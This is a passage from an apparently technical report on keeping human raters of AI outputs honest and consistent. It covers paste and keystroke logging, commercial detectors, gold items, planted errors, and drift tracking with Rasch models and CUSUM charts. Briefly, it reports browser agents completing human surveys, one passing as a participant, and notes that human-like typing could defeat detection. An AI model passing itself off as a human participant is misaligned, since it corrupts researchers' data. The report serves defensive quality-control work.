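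For a panel, it usually makes more sense to leave paste enabled and record it than to disable it. Disabling paste prevents some AI use but also removes one of the main signs of it, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out. When Xu and Malkin disabled it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of responses were of very low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question. Another 13.7% had no keystroke data, probably because participants had tampered with the page. In a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted. After the researchers blocked both actions and added other safeguards, 4.7% of participants in the main study tried to copy or paste. The 45% is an upper bound on AI use, because people copy and paste for other reasons, and the 4.7% excludes anyone who had switched to another method.

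Perplexity's browser agent pasted its answers, so the ordinary rules detected it. Anthropic's Claude browser agent entered text without producing any keyboard events, and the missing keystrokes revealed it. Neither detection method is likely to keep working once someone builds an agent that imitates human typing.

Companies now sell detection as a service, and their accuracy figures need careful reading. Writing for Prolific, Gordon (2026) claims in *Authenticity checks* that the company's check on free-text answers achieved 98.7% precision and a 0.6% false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really involved AI, and it depends on how common AI use is among the answers checked. If both figures come from the same test, at least three in ten of the tested answers must have involved AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the check catches 80% of AI-assisted answers. At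 the same false-positive rate, on a panel where 2% of answers involve AI, its precision would be about 73%, so more than a quarter of the answers it flagged would not have involved AI.

Gordon also claims 100% accuracy for a separate check for autonomous agents. It flagged all 125 surveys that agents had completed and none of the 125 human participants. With only 125 humans in the test, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is more than the share of responses that the Prolific-funded study flagged at twelve of its suppliers. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier shown that an agent could pass as a survey participant, told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

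### Supervised rooms and locked devices

The most direct safeguard is to have people judge items in a room without phones, on computers that can open only the rating page and approved reference material. This works equally well for labels and text. Xu and Malkin suggest that platforms offer the locked browsers some universities use for remote exams, and they regard screen recording as a last resort. Rilla and colleagues list webcams and live video sessions as safeguards. At home, a locked browser doesn't stop people from using a second device, and a webcam may not show one beside the screen.

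None of these studies measured how much supervision reduces AI use among raters. Supervision may also change how raters work. When Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 student volunteers, they did not see some habits common among online participants, such as browsing other websites during the survey. If raters concentrate harder because someone is watching, their verdicts may improve, but the panel's accuracy will then overstate how accurate raters normally are unaided. Supervision also cannot undo the influence of what raters read before the session, so they should not see the items until it starts.

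Because rooms and invigilators are expensive, a developer might supervise only a sample of sessions and use them to check the rest. The rater in the earlier example, who copies the AI on half the items, agrees with it on 87% of items, compared with 74% when working alone. If the developer randomly draws 200 items for the supervised sessions and another 200 for the unsupervised ones, a gap of that size would be hard to explain by chance. The developer would still need to investigate the gap, since fatigue or distraction at home can also change a rater's verdicts.

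### Text classifiers

Software that tries to recognise AI-written text is the weakest of these methods for most rating work. In 2023, the commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. Their own classifier correctly classified 97% to 99% of test summaries, but they had trained it on this exact task, using human summaries written before chatbots were common. A developer whose raters are judging a new model's outputs has no such earlier human work to train on. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude from later research that detectors still lose much of their accuracy when someone paraphrases the text or the subject changes, and that they do even worse on text that a person and an AI wrote together.

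A rater's written reason may be only a sentence long, which may be too little text for a classifier to assess reliably. A more fundamental problem is that a classifier assesses who wrote the explanation, not who made the decision. It could flag a rater who reached a verdict alone and asked a chatbot to tidy up the explanation, and pass one who took the verdict from a chatbot and explained it in their own words.

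### Testing labels when there are no correct answers

When all the developer has is labels, it can look for patterns across many items. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that measures how much a rater's labels have in common with other people's beyond what an AI's labels already explain. It needs several people to judge each item but no correct answers. With two possible labels, it works as follows:

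1. The developer has an AI label the items and sorts them into two groups, those the AI called acceptable and those it called unacceptable.
2. For each item that a rater judged, the developer picks at random another person who judged it. If their labels match, the rater gains a point.
3. The developer then picks at random a different item from the same group that the second person also judged. If the first rater's label on the original item matches the second person's label on this different item, the rater loses a point.
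4. The rater's score is the average result over all their items, with each group weighted by its size.

The third step removes agreement unrelated to the item, such as when both people call nearly everything acceptable. Sorting by the AI's label (conditioning on it, in statistical terms) removes agreement that comes from copying. A rater who always copies that AI gives every item in a group the same label, so their label matches the second person's as often on a different item as on the same one. The points cancel, and the score is close to zero. If there are more than two labels, the method first estimates from the data which pairs of labels occur on the same item more often than chance predicts, and counts those pairs as matches.

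Suppose the AI is right with probability a, each careful rater is right with probability h, and half the items are acceptable. Suppose also that errors are independent and that the AI and the raters err equally often in both directions. Two careful raters then have an expected score of 2a(1 − a)(2h − 1)². With the earlier example's figures, 90% for the AI and 80% for the raters, they agree 68% of the time when judging the same item and 62% of the time when judging different items in the same group, for a score of about 0.065. If one of them copied the AI on a random half of the items, that rater's score would be half as large. Over 100 items, chance alone would typically move a score by about 0.06, so a single batch from this pool would not be enough to identify a copier. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the careful raters' expected score falls to 0.007, because almost all items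 with the same AI label then have the same correct answer.

The method can guard against every possible form of cheating only if the developer's AI labels account for almost everything that the cheaters' AI labels reveal about the truth and about one another. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models, including GPT-4, and found that it generally did not hold. Even two independent sets of answers from the same model shared information that a third set did not explain.

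A weaker assumption is enough to catch simpler cheating, in which a person judges some items honestly and copies an AI or guesses on the rest. The assumption is that, after the developer sorts items by the AI's label, two honest people's judgments have more in common than an AI's judgments have with a person's or another AI's. This usually held when the developer and the cheater used the same model. The one exception was GPT-4 when comparing pairs of AI answers, the test closest to ordinary rating work. Two people copying GPT-4 on that test would have appeared to share more independent information than two honest raters.

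The researchers then took real data and replaced some of the labelers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied an AI on every item, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The data included 3,459 social media comments that workers had labeled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and 10,461 comparisons between AI answers. The researchers measured each method by the chance that it would score a randomly chosen original labeler above a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. When the cheaters copied GPT-4, their method reached between 0.85 and 0.94 for the three kinds of comment label and 0.85 for the comparisons. The best established method reached 0.70 on the comparisons. When few people copied an AI, or each used a different one, older methods that look for outliers also worked well.

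Some original labelers nevertheless scored below the average cheater. They may already have been cheating or had especially hard items. A low score shows only that a rater's labels add little to the AI's, which can result from copying, carelessness or honest agreement. The simulated copiers were also easier to catch than a rater who consults an AI on the hardest tenth of items would be, and the test used old models. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for tasks on which people are still the standard, and they warn that it could reward the wrong kind of agreement if AI becomes much more accurate than people.

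### False accusations and privacy

A score that separates honest raters from cheaters fairly well can still be unfair to individuals. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width and the success rate were 0.85, a cut-off that flagged 5% of honest raters would catch about 43% of cheaters. Among 100 raters of whom nine cheat, the developer would flag about four cheaters and four or five honest people.

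Repeated checks increase the risk of a false flag. With a false-positive rate of 0.6% per session, an honest rater who works 50 sessions has about a one in four chance of being falsely flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, the errors probably recur for the same people, such as those who dictate their answers or draft them in another program.

Researchers have already penalized people on evidence of this quality. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed AI use. Of these, 17 rejected the submissions, 17 blocked the workers and seven withheld payment. A developer has better options because it knows its raters. It can ask them to explain a few verdicts or judge a new batch under supervision. It can also use the scores only to estimate the extent of AI use across a whole panel, without accusing anyone.

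More conclusive evidence usually reveals more about the rater. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to log only patterns of input, such as whether a person typed or pasted, and never sensitive content. That protects a rater who accidentally pastes a password, but it discards useful evidence. Xu and Malkin recorded pasted text from participants who had consented to having their typing logged. In one case, the text included the words "Ask ChatGPT" from a button in the chatbot's interface. Screen recordings can capture private messages, and webcams show people's homes. For a small panel, a supervised room with the developer's own computers may be less intrusive than monitoring at home, because nobody has to inspect a rater's personal device or private space.

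## Known-answer items hidden among ordinary work

A developer can use gold items, whose answers it already knows, to check whether a rater's verdicts are right, even though it often cannot see how the rater reached them. Companies that pay online workers to label data have long relied on this method, and airports use a version of it to check whether security staff still notice weapons.

### Setting up the items

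Known-answer items should come from the same stream as the ordinary work, because items written specially as tests are easier to spot. According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), workers can easily tell attention checks from real questions, so they can pass the checks and still do the real task badly. For *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), researchers drew their known-answer items at random from the 2,310 references that crowd workers were to judge, and worked out the answers by hand.

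The answers to these known-answer items should come from a reference panel or an objective test, because an answer key written with the AI's help would reward raters for copying the AI's mistakes.

Disguising a known-answer item takes some work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe hid 100 old mammograms in the daily work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. They gave each case an invented patient name and record number and a suitable medical history, and no radiologist reported recognising one. An old AI output needs similar care, because its style or an out-of-date reference can reveal that it isn't current work.

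Crowdsourcing projects insert gold items at high rates. In the Wikidata study, two of the six references in each task were gold. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) included two gold recordings in each set of tasks, and in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), at least a fifth of each annotator's judgments were on test questions. Such rates suit workers who may leave after a few tasks, but a developer with permanent raters can insert fewer gold items and add up the results over several weeks.

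In the argument study, annotators received an alert whenever they failed a test question, which also taught them what the task required. But the alert reveals that the item was a test question, so the developer can't reuse it with that annotator. One solution is to keep two sets of test questions, a practice set with immediate feedback and a measurement set without feedback. The developer can then retire each item in the measurement set after a fixed number of uses.

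### Why a rater who copies the AI can pass

A rater who copies the AI on every item gets the AI's score. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 90% of items and the rater is right on 80% when working alone, so with a pass mark of 85%, a rater who copies everything passes and one who works independently fails.

The remedy is to include far more items on which the AI is wrong than a random sample would contain. The table compares a random gold set with one in which the AI is wrong on half the items, again assuming that the rater's errors are independent of the AI's.

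| Rater's behaviour | Score on random gold items | Score when the AI is wrong on half | Error-catch rate | Correct AI verdicts wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Copies the AI on half the items | 85% | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| Copies the AI on every item | 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always contradicts the AI | 10% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

On the second set, the independent rater scores highest, but someone who always agrees with the AI gets the same overall score as someone who never does. The developer therefore needs to separately report the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that the rater catches and the share of its correct verdicts that the rater rejects.

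An error-catch rate of 80% may also be too much to expect, because people and AI tend to make mistakes on the same items. If unassisted raters catch only 60% of the AI's mistakes in the gold set, an assisted rater who also catches 60% shows no sign of over-reliance.

The AI's mistakes are hard to collect because the panel may itself be wrong when it disagrees with the AI. The five-member panel in the earlier example was wrong in about 36% of its disagreements, so that share of the gold items would have the wrong answer if the developer relied on disagreement alone. Each item needs further confirmation, such as an original document or a failed software test.

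Even a correctly labeled set of gold items contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. It leaves out those that fool everyone, so raters will probably catch a larger share of the AI's errors on gold items than in their ordinary work. The set also becomes outdated as the AI improves. If today's assistant gives the right verdict on an item that last year's got wrong, a rater can answer correctly by copying the assistant.

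### Planted errors

A developer can be surer of the answer if it creates the error itself. It can take an output that experts have confirmed as correct, then change a figure, reverse a condition in some code or add a harmful step to an agent's plan. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in agents' output to see whether overseers catch them. They did not test the proposal.

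To test whether raters will overrule their AI assistant, the developer has to make the assistant's verdict wrong, for example by having it approve faulty code. If the developer only plants a bug in the code and the assistant points it out, a rater who simply accepts the comment gets credit for catching a bug the assistant found.

Planted errors can also be easier to notice than natural ones. A model that gets a date wrong may build the rest of its answer around that date, while someone who edits the date afterwards may leave a sentence that contradicts it. Other planted errors, such as a single altered digit, are harder to notice because they come with no other signs of confusion. Before using planted errors, the developer can give unassisted raters a mixture of planted and natural errors and compare how many of each they catch.

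The best evidence on realism comes from airports. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictional. Many countries require TIP, and airports measure each screener's performance by hit rate, the share of fictional threats the screener detects. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

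Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 TIP images from a European airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. After correcting for how they had sampled the images, the researchers found that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that appeared to pass through a shoe heel or float at an odd angle. Screeners' ratings also identified 26% as unrealistic scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In all, 34% had at least one of these problems.

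The problem was much worse when the system placed the weapon among loose items in a tray. Screeners rated 65% of those images as flawed or unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with the weapon in a bag. By analogy, a planted error may be more convincing in a long, complicated answer than in a short, simple one, but it will also be harder to find.

Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that TIP still serves its purpose because screeners found about two-thirds of the images realistic. The study may overstate how often screeners would notice flaws on a busy shift, since its participants had an hour of instruction on what flaws look like and could press a button to outline the fictional weapon.

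The airport's average hit rate was 88%, but screeners may find a smaller share of real weapons if image flaws help them recognise the fictional ones. The hit rate also excludes false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. Likewise, a rater who rejected every output would catch every planted error, so a gold set must also contain correct outputs.

### How many gold items a developer needs

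Suppose a rater has been right on 90% of gold items, and the developer wants to notice if this falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of flagging a rater whose accuracy hasn't changed and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The standard approximation for the number of items is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The square roots measure how much single answers vary at each level of accuracy. The multipliers, 1.645 and 0.842, are the normal-distribution values for the 5% false-flag rate and the 80% chance of detection. The developer needs about 70 gold items, which takes seven weeks for a rater who sees ten a week.

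The developer could flag anyone who makes at least 12 mistakes on 70 items. A rater who is still right 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of making that many, and one who has fallen to 80% has about a 77% chance. A single week's results are much less useful. A rater with 90% accuracy makes two or more mistakes on ten items 26% of the time, so a manager who reacts to a bad week will often accuse someone whose accuracy hasn't changed.

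Detecting a fall in the error-catch rate from 80% to 60%, with the same chances of error, takes about 29 AI mistakes. In a random gold set on which the AI is right 90% of the time, that means 290 items, or 29 weeks at ten a week. If the AI is wrong on half the gold set, 58 items are enough, or about six weeks.

A developer that needs an answer sooner can combine results across raters. If twenty raters each judge ten gold items in a week, they produce 200 judgments, enough to notice a large fall in the group's overall score but not to identify which raters caused it. Raters should see different items where possible, because one unusually hard item could otherwise lower everyone's score. Evans and colleagues treated a whole radiology practice as one observer because each radiologist saw only about eight of the hidden mammograms.

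### Rare errors and what planted ones do about them

As an AI becomes more reliable, raters encounter fewer errors, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans and colleagues added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to radiologists' ordinary clinical work, slowly enough that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of all cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. They also raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases, compared with 20% in the clinic, but that difference was not statistically significant.

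All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. They knew that the session was an experiment, so the prevalence of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues think extra effort is unlikely to explain the laboratory result, because they would expect radiologists to try harder when a real patient seems to be at stake.

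Some kinds of target can also be rare even when targets in general are not. In the phone game Airport Scanner, players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted items with a frequency above 1% in 92% of cases, but spotted the 30 rarest, each with a frequency below 0.15%, in only 27%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying study, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, drew on millions of trials. Similarly, a rater might catch most invented citations, which come up every day, but miss the one answer a year that contains a dangerous medical dose.

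*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from harmless objects did not change reliably, but people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest effects.

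The shift was greater when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues also describe the opposite effect in experiments where people sorted things into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people counted more borderline cases as belonging to it.

Rating AI outputs involves both searching for errors and deciding what counts as one, so it isn't clear which effect would dominate. The sorting experiments could explain why the Chatbot Arena voters grew harsher over time, but so could other things. A developer should therefore check for false alarms as well as missed errors when its AI improves.

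Planted targets can reduce misses by making targets seem more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials that always contained a T and were followed by feedback raised the overall share to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no significant change in false alarms.

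When students in a later experiment searched for both T and O, planting one letter more often mainly helped them find that letter. Another experiment suggested that the improvement came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone. If this carries over to raters, planting arithmetic mistakes will do little to help them notice security holes.

Security staff show a similar benefit. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested screeners on X-ray images of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, forbidden objects were rare in the first three sets of images, common in the fourth and rare again in the fifth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. Wolfe (2016) reports in *Use-inspired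 basic research in medical image perception* that most other remedies have failed in the laboratory.

The evidence isn't all favourable. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether one reader with planted targets could do better than two readers without them. Planting raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with simulated tumours, readers found more of the targets that hadn't been planted but also raised more false alarms, and they showed no convincing improvement in distinguishing images with targets from those without. The study was small, and that experiment began with 14 observers, but Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

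More reports of errors may still be worth having if a second person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. The extra work depends on how many errors the developer plants. Raising the share of items with errors from 4% to 44%, as Chen and Howe did, takes about 71 planted errors for every 100 ordinary items. If 1% of an AI's outputs contain errors, raising that to 10% takes ten per 100.

A developer also has to decide whether it wants to measure raters' normal alertness or increase it. If it plants many errors for one month and then stops, raters will probably catch a larger share of errors that month than in the months that follow. Chen and Howe cite research in which the effect of a burst of frequent targets faded within a few dozen trials.

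A gold set can contain many AI mistakes without causing this problem if gold items are infrequent. Suppose gold items make up 5% of a rater's work, and the AI is wrong on half of them and on 10% of ordinary items. The AI is then wrong on 12% of everything the rater sees, which is unlikely to change the rater's expectations much.

### Recognition and training to the test

Gold items stop working once raters can identify them. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), workers notice and flag gold questions when a project repeatedly draws them from a small pool. Raters can also tell each other which items are gold, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites earlier work showing that collusion can defeat the method.

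Crowdsourcing projects can use small pools of gold items because workers soon leave. For the Wikidata study, researchers estimated the most tasks one worker was likely to do and set aside 45 of the 385 references in each language as gold items. A permanent rater who sees ten gold items a week needs 520 different ones a year to avoid repeats. Software can produce them in bulk by altering items with known answers, but raters may learn to recognise patterns in the alterations, so people should check a sample.

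The developer can look for leaks by comparing scores on old gold items with scores on new ones of similar difficulty. If raters do better only on the old ones, they have probably seen the answers. The developer can also have the reference panel judge some ordinary items after raters have finished them. Raters could not have known in advance that these items would count. Much lower scores on them therefore suggest that raters recognise the usual gold items and take more care over those.

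Raters can also learn which kinds of error the developer usually plants. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for flaws in the images instead of for weapons. Mitchell and colleagues raise the broader concern of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim to improve it. A developer can vary the errors it plants and keep at least one kind out of practice and feedback. If scores rise on the familiar kinds but not on that one, raters have learned to spot the errors they practiced on but have not become better at the work.

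### Deceiving raters

Planting errors misleads people about their own work, but the practice itself can be disclosed. All 14 radiologists in the mammogram study gave written consent, and a hospital ethics board approved the study. They did not know which cases were fictional, and learned that a case was fictional only if they tried to file a final report of an abnormality in it. Chen and Howe went further and told their participants that they had added targets and why, reasoning that a clinic could not deceive professional radiologists.

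A developer can do the same by telling raters that some items are tests, but not which ones, and explaining how it will use the results. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data for performance reviews. If the developer promises to use the results only to arrange breaks or training, it needs to keep them out of decisions about pay and dismissal.

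Planted errors can also do harm outside the test. Evans and colleagues blocked their fictional cases from receiving an official interpretation. Similarly, a developer has to make sure that an agent can't carry out a planted action even if the rater approves it, and that the verdict doesn't enter the training data as if the item were real. If a rater reports a planted emergency, someone should explain at once that it was a test, so that colleagues don't waste time investigating it.

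### Tasks with no single correct answer

For subjective tasks, the developer can define correct answers more loosely. In *ARBEE* (2018), participants judged the emotions of people in video clips. Researchers inserted one of nine control clips into each set of tasks and failed only answers outside an acceptable range. This protected people with reasonable but unusual views, though the researchers acknowledged that such a lenient test missed many participants whose work was poor. Giving partial credit for near misses on a rating scale is a similar compromise.

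Another option is to use only questions with a clear answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes a method for finding preference comparisons with highly certain answers. Such questions can reveal a rater who isn't paying attention. They are less useful for finding one who copies the AI, because the AI will usually get easy comparisons right too. The developer could show a deliberately wrong AI preference on an easy comparison, but this would catch only raters who accept the AI's preference without looking, not those who defer to it only on close comparisons.

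The developer can also look at how often a rater disagrees with the majority. Suppose that on each of 50 comparisons, 80% of the reference panel prefers the same answer. A rater with preferences like those of a random panel member would side with the minority about ten times. A rater who does so twenty times might have unusual tastes or have misunderstood the instructions.

It would also be surprising if a rater never sided with the minority, and this could mean that the rater is copying an AI that predicts majority opinion well. But some people have typical tastes, so the result is a reason to talk to the rater, not to accuse them. When the panel is evenly divided, no answer can count as wrong, and the developer can only check whether a rater's own judgments stay consistent over time.

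## Tracking each rater's standard over time

When the average score of an AI's outputs changes from one month to the next, either the outputs or the raters have changed. Evaluator drift is a change over time in how a rater judges the same kind of item. Gold items can reveal it only on tasks with a correct answer. For questions of tone, helpfulness or acceptable risk, the developer has to compare raters' current judgments with earlier judgments of the same material.

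### Why agreement misses a shared shift

Suppose three raters score the same four answers from 1 to 10 in January and again in June.

| Answer | January scores (raters A, B, C) | June scores (raters A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 8, 7 | 7, 7, 6 |
| 2 | 6, 5, 6 | 5, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 8, 8, 8 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 4 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Average | 6.7 | 5.7 |

All three raters have become one point stricter, yet they agree with each other as much as before. In both months, half of the score pairs match, and scores for the same answer never differ by more than one point. If only rater A had become stricter, the share of matching pairs would have fallen from 50% to 25%, and anyone monitoring agreement would have noticed.

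In ordinary work, the June answers would be new, so a manager who saw scores fall by a point while agreement held steady would probably conclude that the model had got worse.

Raters can drift toward the same new standard even if they never talk to one another. An update to an AI assistant they all use may change how they judge, or they may all expect more because the models they rate have improved.

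### Anchor items and rescoring

An anchor item is an item that raters judge again at intervals so that the developer can see whether their verdicts have changed. It doesn't need a correct answer. Organisations that run large exams do something similar when they repeat an essay question in a later year. They mix a sample of the old essays in with the new ones, hide the original scores, and check whether today's markers score the old essays as the earlier markers did. The method also suits AI outputs because a developer can store them and show them again unchanged.

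Suppose new outputs averaged 6.7 in January and 6.2 in June. In June, the raters also rescore a sample of the January outputs, which average 5.9 this time. The raters have become 0.8 points stricter. By their June standard, the new outputs are 0.3 points better than the January ones, so the model has improved even though its average score fell by half a point. This calculation assumes that the raters' standard has shifted equally for old and new outputs.

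One anchor item is very weak evidence that a rater's standard has changed, because people sometimes contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored language models' answers from 0 to 100. It found 44 cases in which someone scored the same model's answer to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart on different occasions. The search looked only for gaps of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common inconsistent scoring is.

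Averaging over many anchor items removes much of this noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen required a change of about 4.4 points out of 10 for a single score. If errors on different items are independent, the required change falls to about 1 point for an average over 20 items and about half a point for an average over 80.

Raters should rescore anchor items under the same conditions as the first time. If they had an AI assistant in January and a newer version of it in June, a change in their scores could come from the assistant, from their own standards, or from both. Anchor items also can't detect a rater who copies an AI that hasn't changed, because that rater's scores will be stable.

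### Separating severity from quality

Raters usually judge different items, so a low average may mean that a rater is strict or that the rater drew poor outputs. The many-facet Rasch model, which researchers use to analyse essay and speaking exams, estimates the quality of every item and the severity of every rater together. Severity is how harshly a rater scores, compared with other raters on the same items. For a choice between two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, the model is:

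log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − dₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, θ is the quality of the output, β is the rater's severity, and dₖ is the threshold for score k, or how hard it is to earn that score instead of the one below. If quality is 1.5, severity is 0.5 and the threshold is 0, the right-hand side equals 1, and the rater chooses score k over the one below 73% of the time. A rater who is one unit stricter does so 50% of the time.

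The model can separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work only if raters score some of the same items. In *Interrogating the Construct of PRETCO-Oral*, a study of a speaking exam, two raters scored each of 5,032 performances, spread over four occasions, with the examinees' names concealed. A developer can have a second rater judge a random tenth of each rater's items, as long as the shared items link all the raters, directly or through other raters.

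The simplest way to include time is to subtract one more term, βₜ, for the average severity of all raters in month t. But as Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, explains, this term says nothing about individuals. If one rater becomes half a unit stricter and another half a unit more lenient, it doesn't change. The remedy is to give each rater a separate severity in each month:

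log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − βᵣₜ − dₖ

If rater r's severity rises from 0.2 in January to 0.7 in June, an output that had an even chance of getting the higher of two scores in January gets it 38% of the time in June.

Splitting the data by month leaves fewer judgments for each estimate. Uto's version compensates by assuming that a rater's severity this month is probably close to last month's, and it also estimates how much each rater's severity tends to change. In simulations with two raters per essay, this cut the typical error in monthly severity from 0.40 to 0.28, on a scale where writers' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The simulated raters behaved as the model assumes, so the improvement may be smaller with real ones. Uto also told several real raters to change their severity on purpose, for instance by growing stricter each day, so that there was a known pattern for the model to detect.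 A developer could test its own monitoring the same way.

The model can't detect collective drift without anchor items. Suppose every June output is half a unit better than the model estimates and every June rater is half a unit stricter. The two changes cancel in θ − β, so the model predicts the same scores as if neither had happened, and more June data doesn't help. Anchor items resolve the ambiguity because their quality doesn't change between months, so any change in their scores has to come from the raters.

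A rater's discrimination, or how sharply their scores respond to quality, can change as well as their severity. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, multiply the right-hand side of the formula by a discrimination term. If discrimination falls from 1 to 0.5, an output one unit above a threshold gets the higher score 62% of the time instead of 73%, while an output one unit below it gets the higher score 38% of the time instead of 27%. The rater's average may hardly move, but the scores distinguish good outputs from bad ones less reliably. This is closer than a change in severity to what a tired rater, or one who has lost skill, would produce. The model lets discrimination change gradually over a sequence of ratings. It also allows the quality of the previous item to affect the next score, so a developer should vary what comes before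 each anchor item.

### How much raters drift

Uto cites several studies of performance assessments in which some raters' severity stayed stable over time while others' changed gradually. Exam markers usually work from a fixed rubric on one kind of task. People who rate AI outputs may drift more, because their material and instructions change more often.

A more direct measurement comes from *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), which studied an agent that conducts job interviews by video. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings against a rubric. Reviewer A worked throughout, and Reviewer B joined in late May. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

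Rater B's arrival hid the agent's improvement. The raw average rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, effectively zero, which would have suggested that five months of engineering had achieved nothing. The average adjusted for who did the scoring rose by 0.102 a month, and rater A's scores alone rose by 0.124.

Developers need to estimate each reviewer's severity separately for each criterion, because the gap between two reviewers can differ from one criterion to another. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than reviewer A about delays and almost equally strict about the structure of the conversation, but flagged fewer critical failures.

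The gap between the two reviewers also varied, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine shared batches. Chance would not easily explain that much variation, but there was no steady trend. The agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period, so a shift of this size in the gap could badly distort a comparison between two batches. B's critical-failure rate was 7.2 percentage points below A's in their first shared batch and within a point of it from mid-July. The reviewers' standards may have converged, but critical failures had also become rarer, which left less room for disagreement.

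Neither the adjusted trend nor A's own scores can rule out collective drift. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that if both reviewers had relaxed their standards together, the result would look the same as an improving agent. Their best outside evidence is that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Those tickets came from candidates, so they didn't depend on the reviewers. But the mix of candidates also changed, and some groups may complain more readily than others.

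The agent's scores also changed between the software updates the company had logged. A vendor can alter a model without changing its name, so an anchor item has to be a stored output. If the developer stores only the prompt and generates a new answer each time, the material may change too.

### Control charts

A developer that compares each week with the week before will miss a slow change, because no single difference is large. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they are too large to attribute to chance. For one rater, it works as follows:

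1. Each week, the rater rescores ten anchor items. Let x be the average change from the original scores.
2. Convert x to a standard scale, y = (x − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of x during a period when the rater was stable.
3. Update two running totals, both of which start at zero. The upper total becomes max(0, previous total + y − k), and the lower total becomes max(0, previous total − y − k).
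4. Raise an alarm if either total exceeds h.

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting k to half the shift, in standard deviations, that the user wants to detect quickly. JMP, a maker of statistical software, calls the limit h the decision interval.

The invented scores below represent a rater who becomes stricter in week 5. In the stable period, μ was 0 and σ was 0.5 points. The chart uses k = 0.5 and h = 4.

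| Week | Average change, x | Standardized, y | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| 7 | −0.9 | −1.8 | 2.3 |
| 8 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 2.8 |
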